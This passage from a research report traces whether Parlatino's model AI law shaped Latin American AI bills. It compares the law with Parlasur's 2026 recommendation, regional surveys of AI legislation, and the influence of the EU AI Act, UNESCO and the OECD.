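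The Uruguayan labelling bill that Colombia's ministers describe would require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to disclose AI-made content that could mislead. The EU AI Act imposes similar duties. Article 5 of the model law gives people a right to know the logic of an automated decision, but not to know that they are talking to a machine. A bill sponsored by Goñi would be a stronger test of the model law's influence, but none citing the model law has been found.

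Panama has a bill that, like the model law, includes a right to an explanation of automated decisions. According to the same ministers, the bill would also ban harmful deepfakes, including faked voices and phone calls, and make companies retrain or relocate workers affected by AI. The model law has no equivalent of either measure.

These summaries are only a rough guide to the bills. The ministers describe two Costa Rican bills and one from Ecuador in nearly the same words and list the same six sectors for each, from health to public administration. The similarity may come from whoever wrote the summaries rather than from the bills themselves.

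Vanessa de Paul Castro Mora and other Costa Rican deputies used a very different source, ChatGPT-4, to develop bill 23.771, which they filed in 2023. The bill, *Ley de Regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en Costa Rica*, opens by disclosing this and quoting the prompt, which told the chatbot to think like a lawyer and legislative adviser, use technical vocabulary and draft a bill.

Parlatino's drafters also used ChatGPT, though far less. A footnote in the Conceptual Note credits ChatGPT with a passage distinguishing weak AI, built for specific tasks, from strong AI, which would match or surpass human intelligence. Legislators in two countries who ask a chatbot for an AI law may get similar lists of principles, so matching phrases could come from a chatbot rather than from Parlatino, even if they appear in no UNESCO or EU document.

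## Where the model law was cited, and what regional studies say about the bills' sources

The best-documented use of Parlatino's model law is by another regional assembly, Parlasur, which cited it in Recommendation 03/2026, dated 27 April 2026, almost 17 months after Parlatino's assembly approved it. Researchers who study the region's AI bills have mostly looked for the bills' sources in Europe.

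### Parlasur's recommendation

Parlamento del MERCOSUR's *Uso ético y responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) has ten articles and a long preamble, which lists five ethical challenges and credits them to the model law. The challenges are that biased training data can perpetuate discrimination, that it is often hard to understand how an AI system reached a decision, that developers train systems on sensitive personal data, that automation may replace workers, and that responsibility can be unclear, for instance when a self-driving car causes an accident.

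Four of the five entries match the model law almost word for word, including an example about hiring software that discriminates against women. Parlasur reworded the entry on privacy, replacing the call to protect personal data and use it ethically with a call for people to provide it voluntarily and knowingly.

Parlatino took the list, with credit, from a 2023 web article by Pablo Huet on ethics in AI. Parlasur credits only the model law. Without that credit, the matching words would be weak evidence of the model law's influence, because Parlasur could have found Huet's article on its own.

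There are further matches, and some of them have more than one possible source.

| Subject | Model law | Parlasur's recommendation | Likely source of the match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Article 1: create conditions for countries to have basic material for legislating on AI | Article 1: define conditions for member states to have basic guidelines for legislating on ethical AI | Model law |
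| Competent authority | Article 6: each country defines it according to its constitutional and institutional structure | Article 5.2: the same sentence, with "member state" in place of "country" | Model law |
| Teaching | Article 7.4: teach AI in schools, universities and health centres, within the law's principles and rights | Article 7.4: teach AI and digital literacy at all levels, within the recommendation's principles and rights | Possibly the model law |
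| Types of AI | Conceptual Note: software and embedded AI, credited to the European Commission | Preamble: the same two types, nearly the same examples and the same credit | Model law or a European text |
| Principles | Conceptual Note: UNESCO's ten principles | Article 4: the same ten, each with a short explanation | UNESCO |

The sentence on the competent authority is the closest match in the articles. Parlatino's drafters name no source for Article 6. They may have reused a stock phrase from earlier model laws, but Parlatino would still be the source. Parlasur's Article 5.2 also lets the authority issue rules and guidelines, much as Article 7 of the model law does. Article 5.1 goes further and calls for a body to supervise AI in Mercosur.

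Parlasur took much less from Article 5, the core of the model law. Parlasur's recommendation omits the right to disconnect, the right to mediation with a human decision-maker, any general right to have a person review an automated decision, and Article 10's reparation for AI applied without consent. Articles 7 to 10 deal with education, work, communication and health, all of which UNESCO's recommendation also covers. Although its drafters clearly had the model law, Parlasur seems to have used it mainly to frame the text and to have drawn most of the content from UNESCO.

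The recommendation is addressed to the Common Market Council, Mercosur's highest decision-making body, in which ministers represent the member states. It does not bind national parliaments, but it could influence national legislation if the Council acted on it or a national legislator used it. Brazil's members of Parlasur, for example, also sit in the national Congress.

It is not known whether any national bill has cited the recommendation. The main Brazilian, Chilean and Colombian bills predate it, so a search should focus on bills filed or amended after April 2026, especially in Mercosur countries. The search should include both Parlasur and Parlatino, because a sponsor who took the sentence on the competent authority from the recommendation might cite only Parlasur.

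### What the regional studies looked for

In the broadest survey, *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Latin America*, Silva and Garcia collected 157 bills from official legislative websites and dropped those that had been withdrawn, which left 124 from ten countries. Brazil accounts for 94 of these, Argentina and Chile for nine each, and no other country for more than three. The researchers sorted the bills by legal type and by the groups they protect, then compared their definitions with those in the EU AI Act.

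Bills in seven countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Peru, define AI in similar ways, emphasizing autonomy and the outputs a system generates. The bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia use European-style concepts of risk. The Brazilian, Chilean and Colombian bills also come closest to international usage in the terms they use for the companies involved, such as provider, deployer, importer and distributor. The model law does not define these roles, so it cannot be the source of the shared vocabulary.

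Silva and Garcia leave open whether the bills' similarity to the EU AI Act developed independently or through the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad because the EU's market is so large.

Silva and Garcia never mention Parlatino, but their method was unlikely to detect its influence. They recorded the concepts in each bill rather than the texts its sponsors cited. They excluded bills from the executive, such as the one Chile's government filed in 2024. They also excluded all Mexican bills because Mexico's website offered only summaries. They found no AI legislation on Costa Rica's website, although deputies there had filed the bill drafted with ChatGPT in 2023. Searching their published set of bills for Parlatino's name would give much stronger evidence than the lack of any mention in the study.

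González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios (2025), in *Gobernanza global de la IA*, asked the more relevant question of whether Latin America had replicated any of the regulatory models they set out to identify. Their study, published by the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, covers texts from eight international or regional bodies and three countries (the United States, China and the United Kingdom). It examines no Latin American bills, however, so it cannot show whether the region replicated any of the models.

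Parlatino's absence is more significant in this survey, because the researchers wanted to cover as much as possible and included guidelines from the Organization of American States that come with a model policy for its members. They left out the model law, which Parlatino's assembly had approved six months earlier. It would have been a useful contrast, because they criticise risk-based regulation for pushing human rights into the background, and the core of the model law is a list of rights. They may not have known about it or thought it important enough. Either would suggest that the model law had a low profile among specialists. Legislators could still have used it, since Parlatino's delegates received the text directly.

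In *The Rise of AI Authorities?* (*University of Bologna Law Review*, 2026), Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto examine who would enforce the region's AI laws. They expect these laws to develop as data protection law did, with countries adopting broad rules inspired by Europe and then adapting them to their own budgets and institutions. They see the central choice as whether to extend an existing data protection authority's powers or create a specialised agency, as Spain did. The model law offers no guidance on this choice.

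Their account of the history of data protection also shows how a non-binding regional text can gain influence. The Ibero-American Data Protection Network, created in 2003 with Spain in a leading role, issued standards in 2017 to help countries write or update their laws. The standards use the EU's data protection regulation as a benchmark, and the European Commission supported them. Governments also had an economic reason to follow the European model, because the EU lets personal data flow more easily to countries whose protection it considers adequate. Parlatino, which does not appear in this account, could offer no such reward for adopting its model law.

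One case from that history shows that dates and resemblance can mislead about a law's source. Chile passed its first data protection law in 1999, four years after the EU's directive on the subject, and the law is usually counted among those that followed the directive. But Saverino and colleagues report that the directive played no discernible role in the Chilean debates. The law was based on a Spanish one from 1992. AI bills could be wrongly traced to the EU or Parlatino in the same way.

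### Other explanations for the bills

The evidence is strongest for the EU AI Act as a source of the risk-based bills. Several sponsors name it, and some of the bills' wording closely matches the Act's. The Act does not bind Latin American parliaments, and Saverino and colleagues expect most of its influence to come from imitation.

The influence of UNESCO and the OECD is harder to separate from Parlatino's, because the model law draws heavily on UNESCO. But both organisations have direct links to governments. In February 2024, a month before Parlatino's delegates received their draft, a UNESCO forum agreed on technical help for governments that wanted to build UNESCO's recommendation into their laws and policies. According to González Mama and colleagues, Chile and Brazil were in the first group. Officials in those two countries therefore hardly needed Parlatino to learn about UNESCO's principles.

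Countries across the region, including Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru, adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The EU adapted the OECD's definition of AI for its AI Act. A national bill with that definition could have taken it from the OECD, the EU or another country's bill. Even Parlasur's preamble uses wording close to the OECD's original 2019 definition rather than the model law's.

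Legislators also copy from one another. For example, the Colombian ministers used Chile's bill, and two Argentine bills share a definition. A sponsor who had never read Parlatino's model law could pick up its ideas this way, but only if an earlier bill had drawn on it.

The model law defines no offences, so it could not supply the main provisions of a criminal bill. Silva and Garcia classify 44 of the 124 bills they studied as criminal and 41 as regulatory. Brazil has 36 of the criminal bills, and Chile has five. One Brazilian bill would make the use of AI an aggravating circumstance in a crime. Bills to protect children and women often target the use of their images in sexual content. Silva and Garcia found no criminal bills in Bolivia, Colombia, Peru, Uruguay or Venezuela, and they take this as a sign that domestic policy, rather than international demand, drives such proposals.

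Business pressure can also shape a bill indirectly, through the foreign law it follows. Saverino and colleagues report that lobbying by technology companies, other industries and EU member states won significant concessions in the final AI Act. A Latin American bill that copies the Act may import some of them. One possible example is the rule that lets a company judge for itself whether its product qualifies for an exemption from the high-risk rules. González Mama and colleagues cite criticism that this could amount to self-regulation. It isn't clear that lobbying produced this rule, but the exemptions reappear in Diego Giuliano's Argentine bill as a medium-risk class.

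### Influence without a citation

Parlatino may have had a weaker kind of influence that citations would not reveal. A deputy could have returned from one of its 2024 meetings convinced that the country needed an AI law, and asked staff to draft a bill. The staff might then have used the EU AI Act for the rules and UNESCO for the principles. The bill's explanatory memorandum would not mention the model law, even though Parlatino had helped to start the bill.

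The way other non-binding texts work gives this argument some support. Saverino and colleagues write that texts from the OECD, UNESCO and other UN bodies give lawmakers a common vocabulary and shared expectations. They also suggest that the EU AI Act may matter less as a text to copy than as a starting point for wider discussion. If that is true of a binding law with a huge market behind it, citation may be too demanding a test of the Parlatino model law's influence.

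But almost any bill filed after the meetings would fit this account, even one whose sponsor had never heard of the model law. Legislators had many other reasons to take up AI. González Mama and colleagues attribute much of the new political interest to the public release of generative AI systems, which produce text, images and other content. Parliamentary leaders also discussed AI outside Parlatino. In November 2024, the heads of the G20 countries' parliaments met in Brasília and adopted a declaration calling for safe, transparent and human-centred AI, although Argentina dissociated itself from it.

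Better evidence would have to come from the people involved. Researchers could ask sponsors and their staff what prompted a bill and which texts they had read. They could also check whether legislators who attended Parlatino's 2024 meetings were more likely to file their first AI bill afterwards than colleagues from the same parties who did not attend. This comparison would need care because legislators already interested in AI were probably more likely to attend.

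Interviews with the two Paraguayan deputies who reported on the July 2024 conference would be a good place to start, and could establish whether anyone in their chamber later used the model law.
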